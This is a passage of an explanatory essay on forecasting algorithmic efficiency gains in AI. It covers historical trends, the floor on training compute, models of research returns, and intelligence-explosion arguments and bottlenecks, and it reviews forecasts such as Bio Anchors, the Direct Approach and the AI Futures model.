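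*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), an earlier study by Béla Nagy and colleagues, tested six formulas on 62 technologies. Errors again grew with the length of the forecast. The most accurate formula was Wright's law, in which cost falls with the total amount produced so far. Moore's Law, in which cost falls with time, did almost as well because production had usually grown exponentially. While production grows that way, the two formulas give similar predictions, but they would diverge if it stopped growing. AI research effort has likewise risen along with efficiency, so it is unclear whether the gains depend on effort or on time.

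These models also hold the average rate of progress constant, but in linear programming that rate changed. By 2001 solvers had become about 1,000 times as fast in fourteen years, or 1.64x a year. That record is as long as the one for deep learning, and the rate is almost the same as Hernandez and Brown's. Extending the trend to 2020 would have predicted a further gain of about 12,000-fold, but Koch and colleagues measured a ninefold gain. The forecast would have been about 1,300 times too high, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different test problems. Under the model with the illustrative K of 1.5x, the chance of missing by that much is about 1 in 100.

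### Why one capability cannot keep getting cheaper

Arithmetic also limits how long such trends can last. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 kept falling at a constant rate, the requirement would be as follows.

| Rate | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x every 5 years | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²³ |
| 2x every 16 months | 1 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
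| 3x a year | 3 × 10²⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 1 × 10¹¹ |
| 10x a year | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁵ | less than 1 |

If algorithmic efficiency kept improving 3x a year, then after twenty years a developer could train a model as capable as GPT-4 with less compute than AlexNet used in 2012. After thirty years, the training run would need only about 10¹¹ FLOP. English Wikipedia has roughly five billion words, so training on it once would allow 20 operations per word. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train a model with about three parameters.

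The developer could choose a much smaller text. Ten million words would allow 10,000 operations per word, enough for a model with around 1,700 parameters. But so few parameters could not hold the information in those words, let alone the law, medicine and dozens of languages that GPT-4 can handle. A cleverer method might not follow the rule of six, but it would still have to take in and store the information.

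If algorithmic efficiency improved 10x a year, training would take only 2 × 10⁵ operations after twenty years, too few to process each letter of a full-length novel even once. A developer could copy a finished model without any training, but only because someone else had already trained it.

So neither 3x nor 10x a year can last for decades for a fixed capability. This test doesn't rule out the original rate of 2x every 16 months. Thirty years at that rate would reduce the compute needed to train a model as capable as GPT-4 to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about what the base Transformer took in 2017. That would be astonishing, but not absurd in the same way.

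### An algorithmic Moore's Law

A trend can outlast any single capability if new ones keep arriving. Hernandez and Brown suggested that there might be an algorithmic Moore's Law of this kind, "about progress on the frontier of optimization problems" rather than any one problem. An optimization problem is a search for the best solution by some measure, such as training a neural network to find the parameters that give the lowest loss.

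Suppose a new capability appears every two years, and the compute needed to train each one falls 10x a year for four years and then stops falling. A researcher who always measures the newest capability will find a rate of 10x a year as long as new ones keep appearing. After twenty years, the yearly gains multiply to 10²⁰, but the compute needed for any one capability has fallen by at most 10,000x. This is an extreme version of what happened when Bixby multiplied averages over a changing set of solver problems.

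If AI follows the pattern of the solvers, rapid progress on a new capability is a poor guide to how far the compute needed to train it will eventually fall. The halving time in the AlexNet data lengthens, which fits this pattern, though the data are limited. It may be reasonable to apply a rate of 10x a year to powerful AI for the first few years after it appears, but much less reasonable after ten years.

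Hernandez and Brown thought long-term exponential progress would be more plausible if their result extended an older trend in optimization. Solvers, chess programs and satisfiability solvers all improved for twenty years or more, so the older record supports them on duration, though less on speed. They wrote before Koch and colleagues published their results, and the 13-month doubling they relied on was the fastest they knew of in any related field.

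The speed of such a trend also depends on how much gains in one capability carry over to the next. A better way to train any network helps developers with whatever they try next, but an improvement that works only on images has to be replaced when the field moves on to language. Encouragingly, most of the techniques behind the AlexNet gains were fairly general.

### Where the floor may lie

The Wikipedia argument shows that there is a floor, but the real floor is probably far higher than 10¹¹ FLOP. Estimates of the floor for human-level ability are most commonly based on how much computation a person uses to learn.

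Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of the brain's computing power in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance on its tasks, given the right software. Plausible values ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If a human lifetime of learning is taken as thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds, it would require about 10²⁴ FLOP, with a range from 10²² to 10²⁶.

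Today's largest training runs probably use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the resulting models still can't do everything a person can. If human-level ability can be learned with 10²⁴ FLOP, these runs use at least a hundred times more compute than necessary.

Suppose the first powerful AI takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train and that human learning is as efficient as learning can get. The table gives the number of years until the compute needed to train an equally capable AI falls to the amount a human uses to learn.

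| Compute in a lifetime of learning | Possible reduction | At 2x every 16 months | At 3x a year | At 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100x | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10,000x | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| 10²² FLOP | 1 million x | 27 | 13 | 6 |

In all of these cases, training compute stops falling within thirty years, and at 10x a year it stops within six. It could still become very small by present standards, since 10²⁴ FLOP is less than GPT-4 took.

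The brain may be a bad yardstick, though, and the floor it implies could be too high or too low. A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so a person does not start learning from nothing. An AI developer may have to use compute to discover what evolution has already built in, which would make the practical floor higher than a human lifetime suggests. The brain may also do things for which digital chips need many more operations than Carlsmith allowed.

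The brain is evidence that efficient learning is possible, but nothing suggests that evolution found the most efficient way to learn. The brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and each person has to learn arithmetic from scratch. An AI model can train on carefully selected examples, and many copies can learn at once and pool the results. Language models also already store far more facts than any person knows, so the compute a brain uses over a lifetime doesn't measure the compute these models need for their particular mix of abilities.

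In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimate that roughly 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement will remain when AI can fully automate AI research. The estimate is a judgment rather than a measurement, and it allows for AI that learns more efficiently than humans. At 3x a year, 6 orders of magnitude would last less than thirteen years, and 16 would last more than thirty-three.

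## What keeps the rate up: researchers, compute and automated research

Even if algorithmic efficiency could improve by many more orders of magnitude, someone has to find the improvements. In most fields with a long record of steady progress, the number of researchers has kept growing.

Computer chips are the standard example of steady progress that depended on a growing number of researchers. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that keeping Moore's Law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. A chart of the steady doubling doesn't show this growth, so the progress seems to come from the passage of time alone. But each researcher contributed less than an eighteenth as much as before, and progress would have slowed if chipmakers had kept their 1970s staffing.

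*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) recounts that Bloom and colleagues found the same combination of rising effort and falling productivity across a range of industries, products and firms. It adds that progress can speed up even as each improvement takes more work, if enough people work in parallel and build on shared methods and results.

### A model of research progress

Charles Jones had published a simple model of this in 1995, and forecasters now apply it to AI:

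dA/dt = A^(1−b) × E^k

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and E is the research input, such as researchers or compute for experiments. The constant b sets how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises. The constant k sets how much extra research input speeds up progress at any one time, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A:

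g_A = E^k / A^b

For g_A to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. The top grows at k times the growth rate of E, and the bottom at b times the growth rate of A. So steady progress requires

g_A = (k/b) × g_E

The ratio k/b is the returns to research, r. If r is 1, doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency. If r is 2, it quadruples efficiency.

Ideas can get harder to find even when r is well above 1. Over roughly four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so r for chips was about 5.

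The growth rates in the formula are logarithmic, so halving a growth rate of 3x a year gives √3, or 1.73x a year. Suppose efficiency improves 3x a year because research input triples every year, with k and b both equal to 1. If the growth rate of research input then halves, efficiency growth slows gradually, to about 2.2x a year after one year and 1.9x after two, and eventually settles at 1.73x.

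The table starts from the same position and shows the total gain in efficiency for different growth rates of research input.

| Growth of research input from now on | Gain after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 59,000 | 3.5 billion | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1.73x a year | about 490 | about 118,000 | about 29 million |
| 1.1x a year | 19 | 67 | 190 |
| None | 12 | 23 | 34 |

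If research input stops growing, then after a little over six years progress falls below the slowdown marker of 2x every 5 years, even though as many people are working on it as before.

### How fast the inputs have grown

The main inputs to AI research have been people and compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects estimates of both. Total staff at frontier labs grew about 2x to 3x a year from 2023 to 2025, though nobody outside the labs knows how many of the new employees were researchers. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a lower figure for OpenAI, 1.6x a year.

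Experiments take far more compute than the final training runs that produce released models. In 2024, final runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute. No good data track experiment compute alone over time, but the world's total AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3x a year.

None of these growth rates can continue for decades. If a lab with 5,000 employees tripled its staff every year, it would take about 13 years to employ more people than there are on Earth. At 1.6x a year, it would take about 30 years.

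Computing capacity has more room to grow because chips improve, but it runs into a similar problem. Twenty years of growth at 3.3x a year would be a 23-billion-fold increase. If a dollar buys 1.5x as much computation each year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, better hardware would contribute a factor of about 3,300, and spending would have to rise 7-million-fold to make up the rest. An industry that started at $1 billion a year would end up spending $7 quadrillion a year, dozens of times the world's annual output.

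### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay new capabilities. They measured capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months.

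Their model makes three main assumptions:

- Time horizon depends on effective compute.
- Efficiency follows Jones's equation, with experiment compute as the only research input.
- Training compute and experiment compute grow in proportion to each other.

Compute growth then affects time horizon in two ways, through larger training runs and through better algorithms. Since both compute and time horizon had grown at steady rates, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving compute growth would also halve the growth of time horizon.

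As a partial check, they looked at how time horizon rises with training compute within two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Their model predicts straight, parallel lines on logarithmic scales. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after a correction for how developers had divided compute between parameters and data. The lines flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute, and the authors do not consider the evidence decisive.

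The forecast uses an estimate of OpenAI's compute from 2018 to 2025, reconstructed from tax filings and Epoch AI data. For later years it uses OpenAI's spending projections, reported by a news outlet in September 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Agents that succeed on half of month-long tasks would arrive four years later than if the old trend continued, and agents that succeed on 80% of them would arrive seven years later. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

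If the flattening is real, the delays are longer. The delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

The assumption about experiment compute makes little difference to this result, though it looks extreme because people matter too. When Whitfill and colleagues added research staff to the model, halving compute growth cut time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The assumption matters much more for automated research, because if extra researchers cannot speed up progress, neither can AI researchers, however many a lab runs. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the forecast only for a world where software progress does not accelerate itself.

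Compute and time horizon grew over the same few years, so it is hard to tell whether compute drove the growth in time horizon or both rose with investment in AI.

### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI can do all the research, and that better algorithms let a developer run proportionally more AI researchers on the same chips. E then grows in step with A. Putting A in place of E in the growth equation gives

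g_A = A^(k−b)

If r is above 1, k is larger than b and the growth rate rises as efficiency improves. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls. If r is 1, it stays constant.

With k = 1 and r = 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the later ones together take less than ten, so efficiency would become infinite within 14 months. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

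Efficiency can't become infinite, so the model must fail at some point. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth of this kind happens only if the time needed to develop a better AI system and put it to work on the next one falls rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without meeting that condition.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the evidence, though mixed, makes an intelligence explosion plausible. They define this as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They note that training runs can take three months or more, though developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch. The paper has more than 20 authors, including employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics.

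The assumption that E grows in step with A also may not hold. Ho points out in the Epoch AI essay that the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on inference efficiency, which need not improve at the same rate as A.

### Why estimates of r fall on both sides of 1

While progress is steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes both to be 3x a year, so its estimate of r is exactly 1. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill with central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. Whitfill and colleagues take a value of about 0.95 for OpenAI from the same analysis.

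Modest changes in the assumptions move r from one side of 1 to the other. In the last two rows of this table, larger training runs account for half of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale), and that half would disappear if training compute stopped growing.

| Efficiency growth | Growth of research input | r |
|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 3x a year | 1.0 |
| 3x a year | 2x a year | 1.6 |
| 10x a year | 3x a year | 2.1 |
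| 3x a year, half from larger training runs | 3x a year | 0.5 |
| 10x a year, half from larger training runs | 3x a year | 1.0 |

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote a 2025 Forethought report on whether automated research would cause an explosion, argue that 3x a year is too low an estimate of efficiency gains. Ho now agrees and thinks correcting it should raise estimates of r several-fold. Under the formula, going from 3x to 10x a year roughly doubles r.

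Ho also thinks that most existing estimates credit researchers with gains that came from scaling up training, such as the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs. Those gains would mostly stop in a software-driven intelligence explosion, because the explosion would happen too fast for developers to build many more chips. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts the point. It says that if algorithmic progress would be half as fast with constant training compute, r would also be half as large, which "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

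The last row of the table combines both corrections, and r is again about 1. The share of one half is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real share at the frontier.

Research input is changing too. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research input is now growing much faster than 3x a year, efficiency must also improve faster for r to stay the same.

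A small difference in r could have large consequences. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half.

### Bottlenecks

#### Compute

Ho leans towards thinking limits on compute will prevent an explosion. Algorithms might improve a great deal with training compute held constant, but he suspects such improvements are hard to find, since otherwise researchers would probably have found more already. Still, he gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

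One reply is that researchers have had little reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs. Training budgets have been growing fast, so methods that work well in larger runs have been the most valuable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that if compute stayed fixed, researchers, human or AI, might turn to methods for small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Ho also allows that gains from better data, such as new practice environments for reinforcement learning, might depend less on the size of the training run.

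Compute for experiments is a separate limit, because researchers have to test their ideas and some changes that help small models fail in large ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labs can substitute researchers for compute. If the two are good substitutes, a huge AI workforce could make progress with the chips a lab already has; otherwise, most of that workforce would be waiting for experiments to finish.

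The results are inconclusive. Chan and colleagues read the limited data as ruling out a software-driven explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow that way. Researchers can already use small experiments to predict some results at larger scales, and automated researchers might get better at it.

#### Working in parallel

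Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, questions Jones's model itself, because its equation implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in any length of time. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

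AI research has steps of this kind too. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run finish sooner. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine their findings.

Trammell therefore adds to the model the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work and put it back together. If these improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual conclusions hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than efficiency improves, progress accelerates more gradually. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress but not keep it rising.

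AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share everything they write. Trammell expects this to give a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to share its blind spots and so add less than the same number of different people would. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how strong these limits are, and doesn't claim that they will prevent or even delay an explosion.

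#### Data

Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate from past efficiency gains. Some of those gains came from better data, which developers have mostly obtained from people. Once AI is better than those people, it will have to create better examples than any that exist. It will also have to learn techniques it has just invented, without the millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that exist for today's methods.

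Forethought argues that these problems would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. If every step takes 50% longer than it otherwise would, each step can still be shorter than the one before. The author would be surprised if data problems made the whole process take more than twice as long.

This depends on the handicap being about the same at every step. If each gain in data quality above the human level were harder than the last, b in Jones's equation would be higher and r therefore lower, which could stop the acceleration. The argument for a constant handicap is plausible, but there is no evidence yet from systems well beyond human level at research. Forethought notes that progress may not have slowed in areas where data is already close to the best people can produce, which would suggest a small effect.

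### How much AI speeds up research now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and fellow economists, tries to work out whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks by the same method as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double the lab's research effort, so each point must add about 15% to that effort.

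Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required nearly 12-fold growth.

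Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is getting stronger but cannot yet sustain an acceleration. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes only staff productivity, which is one part of research effort. Both points strengthen their conclusion.

A different value of r could weaken this conclusion, however. If efficiency improves 10x a year while research input triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% per point, below the 9%. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

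Other measurements from the labs have also risen quickly, but they measure different things:

- Technical workers in a METR survey published in May 2026 reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
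- The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, as Chan and colleagues report.

Most of these figures come from companies reporting on their own products, and a lab can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress. A METR experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun comes closer to measuring research output. AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their performance roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Humans kept finding improvements at about $2,500 per 1% speedup.

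That suggests agents quickly use up the easy improvements and then get stuck. But the agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task, and newer models than the ones tested may get further before they level off.

### What a constant rate would require

The feedback loop can speed up efficiency gains even if it cannot sustain itself. At 9% per point and with r equal to 1, a 1% gain in efficiency raises research effort enough to produce a further 0.56%, which produces a further 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Ignoring any growth in training compute, if people and chips supplied 10% annual growth in research input, efficiency would eventually grow about 24% a year, which is far less than 3x a year.

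So algorithmic efficiency could keep growing 3x a year for decades only if one of three things happened. Research staff and computing capacity could keep growing at their recent pace, which is impossible for that long. AI could take over the research, with feedback exactly strong enough to offset diminishing returns, but slightly stronger or weaker feedback would make progress speed up or fade. Or limits on parallel work could hold automated research to ordinary exponential growth, as in Trammell's third case, though there is no reason that rate should match today's.

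Anyone who expects a slowdown has to show that AI systems doing research can't make up for slower growth in staff and chips. The best evidence would be that progress slows sharply when training compute stays constant, or that AI agents stop finding improvements no matter how many a lab runs. Ho suggests repeating the experiments on older and newer methods at larger scales, and testing how progress changes when researchers run short of compute.

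Acceleration would require r to be above 1 after removing the gains from larger training runs. Each new model would also have to raise the whole lab's output by more than the threshold, and extra AI researchers would have to remain useful as their numbers grew. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for a fixed time to see when they start duplicating one another's work.

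Labs already have some of the most useful evidence, including how fast their own efficiency is improving and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI. Cunningham and colleagues have asked labs to publish it. They also suggest that labs randomly give research teams different amounts of staff and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of either.

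## When powerful AI would arrive

To turn a rate of efficiency gain into an arrival date, a forecaster needs two more numbers: how fast physical training compute will grow, and how much effective compute powerful AI requires. Suppose it requires G times as much as today's largest training run. If physical compute grows by a factor of c each year and efficiency by a factor of a, effective compute grows by c × a. It reaches the target after T years, when (c × a)^T = G. Taking logarithms gives

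T = ln G / (ln c + ln a)

The table shows T in years for G = 10⁶. This value of G is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one. A c of 5 is slightly above the recent growth in compute for the largest training runs. A c of 1.3 would mean that spending has stopped growing and extra compute comes only from better chips.

| Efficiency gain per year | Wait at c = 5 | Wait at c = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
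| 1.15x | 8 | 34 |
| 1.68x | 6.5 | 18 |
| 3x | 5 | 10 |
| 10x | 3.5 | 5.4 |

A fall in efficiency gains from 3x a year to the slowdown marker of 1.15x delays powerful AI by less than three years while spending is growing quickly, but by 24 years once spending stops growing.

Spending can't sustain the faster pace for long. Five years at c = 5 would turn a $1 billion training run into a $400 billion one, even if the computation a dollar buys grew 1.5x a year. If compute instead grows 5x a year for three more years and 1.3x a year after that, powerful AI would arrive after about 7 years with efficiency improving 3x a year, 12.5 years at 1.68x, and 24 years at 1.15x.

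Even this calculation treats compute growth (c) and efficiency growth (a) as independent, although slower compute growth would probably slow efficiency gains too. That makes a long period of slow compute growth and fast efficiency growth the least likely combination, unless AI takes over much of the research.

The formula also explains why Hernandez and Brown thought their result should change short-term expectations only modestly but might change long-term ones a lot. From 2012 to 2018, the compute in the largest training runs grew about 8x a year and efficiency about 1.7x. Without efficiency gains, developers would have needed only about 25% longer to reach the same effective compute. If compute grew only 1.3x a year (c = 1.3), losing the 1.68x annual efficiency gain would triple the wait in the example, from 18 years to 53.

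### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report (2020) was the best-known forecast of this type. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of a human brain and the total computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history, to estimate how much training compute human-level AI might need. She took a weighted average of these guesses and estimated when developers would have that much effective compute.

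Cotra based her estimate of efficiency gains mainly on Hernandez and Brown. But she suspected that a narrow task with a clear benchmark would improve faster than a broad capability nobody had yet trained, which might also need separate progress on vision, language and movement. She therefore used a slower rate of about 1.3x a year, which halves the compute needed every 2.6 years instead of every 16 months. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her median date for powerful AI fell in the 2050s.

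In 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He drew on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the forecast's inputs with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it had grown 10.7x. Algorithmic efficiency had improved 3x a year instead of the expected 1.3x, which accounts for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

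Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and human-level AI in Cotra's model at about twelve orders of magnitude. The waiting-time formula roughly shows how much each assumption matters over that gap. It assumes constant growth, so it doesn't reproduce Cotra's own median.

| Assumed growth from 2020 | Effective compute per year | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs | 3.6x | 22 years |
| Hernandez and Brown's efficiency rate, unadjusted | 4.7x | 18 years |
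| Efficiency corrected to 3x a year | 8.3x | 13 years |
| All inputs corrected | 10.7x | 12 years |

Alexander attributes the error to Hernandez and Brown's choice of an easy target, AlexNet's accuracy. By this calculation, though, the AlexNet rate accounts for only about five of the eight and a half years between the first and third rows. The other three and a half or so come from Cotra's decision to use a slower rate.

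The biological comparisons mattered less than the growth rate of effective compute, though they attracted most of the criticism. Alexander reports that the forecast barely changes if the brain is the only anchor, with AI that can handle tasks lasting hours to days. This is because a tenfold error in the compute requirement shifts the date by less than two years when effective compute grows 3.6x a year, while an error in the growth rate affects every year of the forecast.

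Cotra gave less than a 10% chance that powerful AI would arrive as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, had argued that the model's forecast was overconfident because it assumed a single fixed rate of efficiency growth. Using a range of rates that could change over time would have spread the forecast over more years and might have shown how much it depended on the growth rate.

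A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubted that a better efficiency estimate would have fixed the forecast. Social pressure may already have favored a date that sounded reasonable, so forecasters might have offset a higher rate by changing other inputs. This can't be checked, but it is a general problem for models with several inputs set by judgment.

The rate of efficiency gains also affects how much remains of Cotra's gap between GPT-3's training compute and the compute human-level AI would need. Suppose training human-level AI with 2020 methods would take 10³⁵ FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 took, and today's largest training run takes 10²⁶ FLOP.

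| Efficiency gain per year since 2020 | Remaining distance, G | Wait at c = 5 | Wait at c = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15x | 430 million | 11 years | 50 years |
| 1.68x | 44 million | 8 years | 22 years |
| 3x | 1.4 million | 5 years | 10 years |
| 10x | 1,000 | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |

A forecaster who is wrong about the rate will therefore misjudge both how far developers have already come and how much progress they will make in the future. This makes the gap between 3x and 10x a year matter more here than in the first table.

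On his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky drew a less precise conclusion from the report. If models kept growing and becoming more efficient at Cotra's rates, the compute required under even her highest estimates would probably become affordable this century. That conclusion can hold even if G is far off, but it depends on the trends lasting for decades.

### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecast that estimated the compute requirement from language models instead of biology. Its method, called the Direct Approach, rests on the idea that a model could do a scientist's written work if an expert judge couldn't tell its output from a human's.

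The gap between a language model's loss L and its floor E measures how much evidence each token, or piece of text, gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote it. Human judges are slower, by a factor s. If a judge wants odds of 10 to 1 before deciding, the number of tokens needed is roughly

K = s × ln 10 / (L − E)

Epoch AI's central value for s is 53, and for K it is about 21,000 tokens, the length of a long scientific paper. Together, these values require L − E to fall to about 0.006. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a model trained with 2023 methods would need roughly 10³⁴ FLOP to reach that level.

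This estimate is extremely sensitive to K, the length of text. Doubling K multiplies the compute requirement by about 90. Varying K alone across Epoch AI's 80% range, from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, changes the requirement by 13 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's staff chose this range in an internal poll, and Epoch AI calls such inputs "highly speculative".

Epoch AI treats the requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP as a soft upper bound, because AI might learn to reason well in some way that takes less compute than imitating human text. It therefore reduces the distance between 10³⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest training runs in 2023, by two-sevenths on a logarithmic scale. This lowers the requirement to between 10³¹ and 10³² FLOP, or about 2.4 million times the largest 2023 runs.

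The efficiency rate comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's study of vision models, which found about 2.5x a year. Epoch AI multiplies the logarithm of that rate by a factor for how well the rate carries over to transformative AI, AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In the published specification, the median factor is about two-thirds, which would reduce 2.5x to 1.8x a year.

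The Direct Approach also limits the total gain. If U is the gain that steady growth would produce and M is the maximum, the gain in the model is

M × (1 − e^(−U/M))

While U is far below M, the limit makes almost no difference. When U reaches M, the gain is 63% of the maximum, and after that it levels off quickly. The median for M is about five orders of magnitude, with an 80% range of roughly 2 to 12. At the median, efficiency would improve by 1.8x a year for about twenty years before leveling off.

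The median arrival date was 2029, with a 57% chance of arrival by 2030 and an 85% chance by 2050. Epoch AI did not present these as its overall views, and it did not report testing how the date depends on the efficiency rate. As a rough check, if the central requirement above holds and physical compute grows 4.5x a year from 2023, transformative AI would arrive in 2029 if algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5x a year, in 2030 at 1.68x and in 2032 at 1.15x.

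Slower algorithmic progress moves the median by only a few years, because spending is still growing fast. It matters far more in the simulations where AI arrives late. One in ten simulations had not reached transformative AI by 2084. By then spending would usually have hit its assumed limit as a share of world output, so most further progress would have to come from better chips and algorithms.

### Forecasts in which AI speeds up the research

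Cotra's model and the Direct Approach extend a trend. Tom Davidson's takeoff model, published in 2023, is meant to explain the trend by including the research that produces it, so in the model, AI that automates some of this research speeds up progress. Its other inputs were close to Cotra's, including efficiency gains of 1.3x a year. Adding this feedback moved the median arrival date from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. When Crox replaced the inputs with Epoch AI's numbers, the date moved to 2030.

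The corrections moved the date by thirteen years, slightly more than the feedback had. Crox changed several inputs at once, so not all of the shift comes from efficiency. Feedback should also amplify any error in the rate, because a delay in reaching useful automation also delays the help it gives to research.

#### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, a group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, maintains a newer model of this kind. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, AI Futures Project described three ways to estimate how much effective compute this takes:

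- Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.
- Revenue at the leading AI company has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring.
- The forecasters also use METR's time horizon, but they trust it less because it is unclear what length of task corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does.

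A simple version of the first method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that uplift was 2x in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would provide 20x. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32x would add less than four months, whereas lengthening the doubling time to eight months would add more than a year.

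The full model starts with capabilities rising by 15 points a year on the Epoch index, rather than assuming a fixed rate of efficiency gains. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. If so, hardware, spending and efficiency together are increasing effective compute about 10x a year. AI automation then speeds up progress in the model, while slower growth in staff and chips holds it back. AI Futures Project told a reader that this slower growth is one reason its forecasts leave a substantial chance of much later dates.

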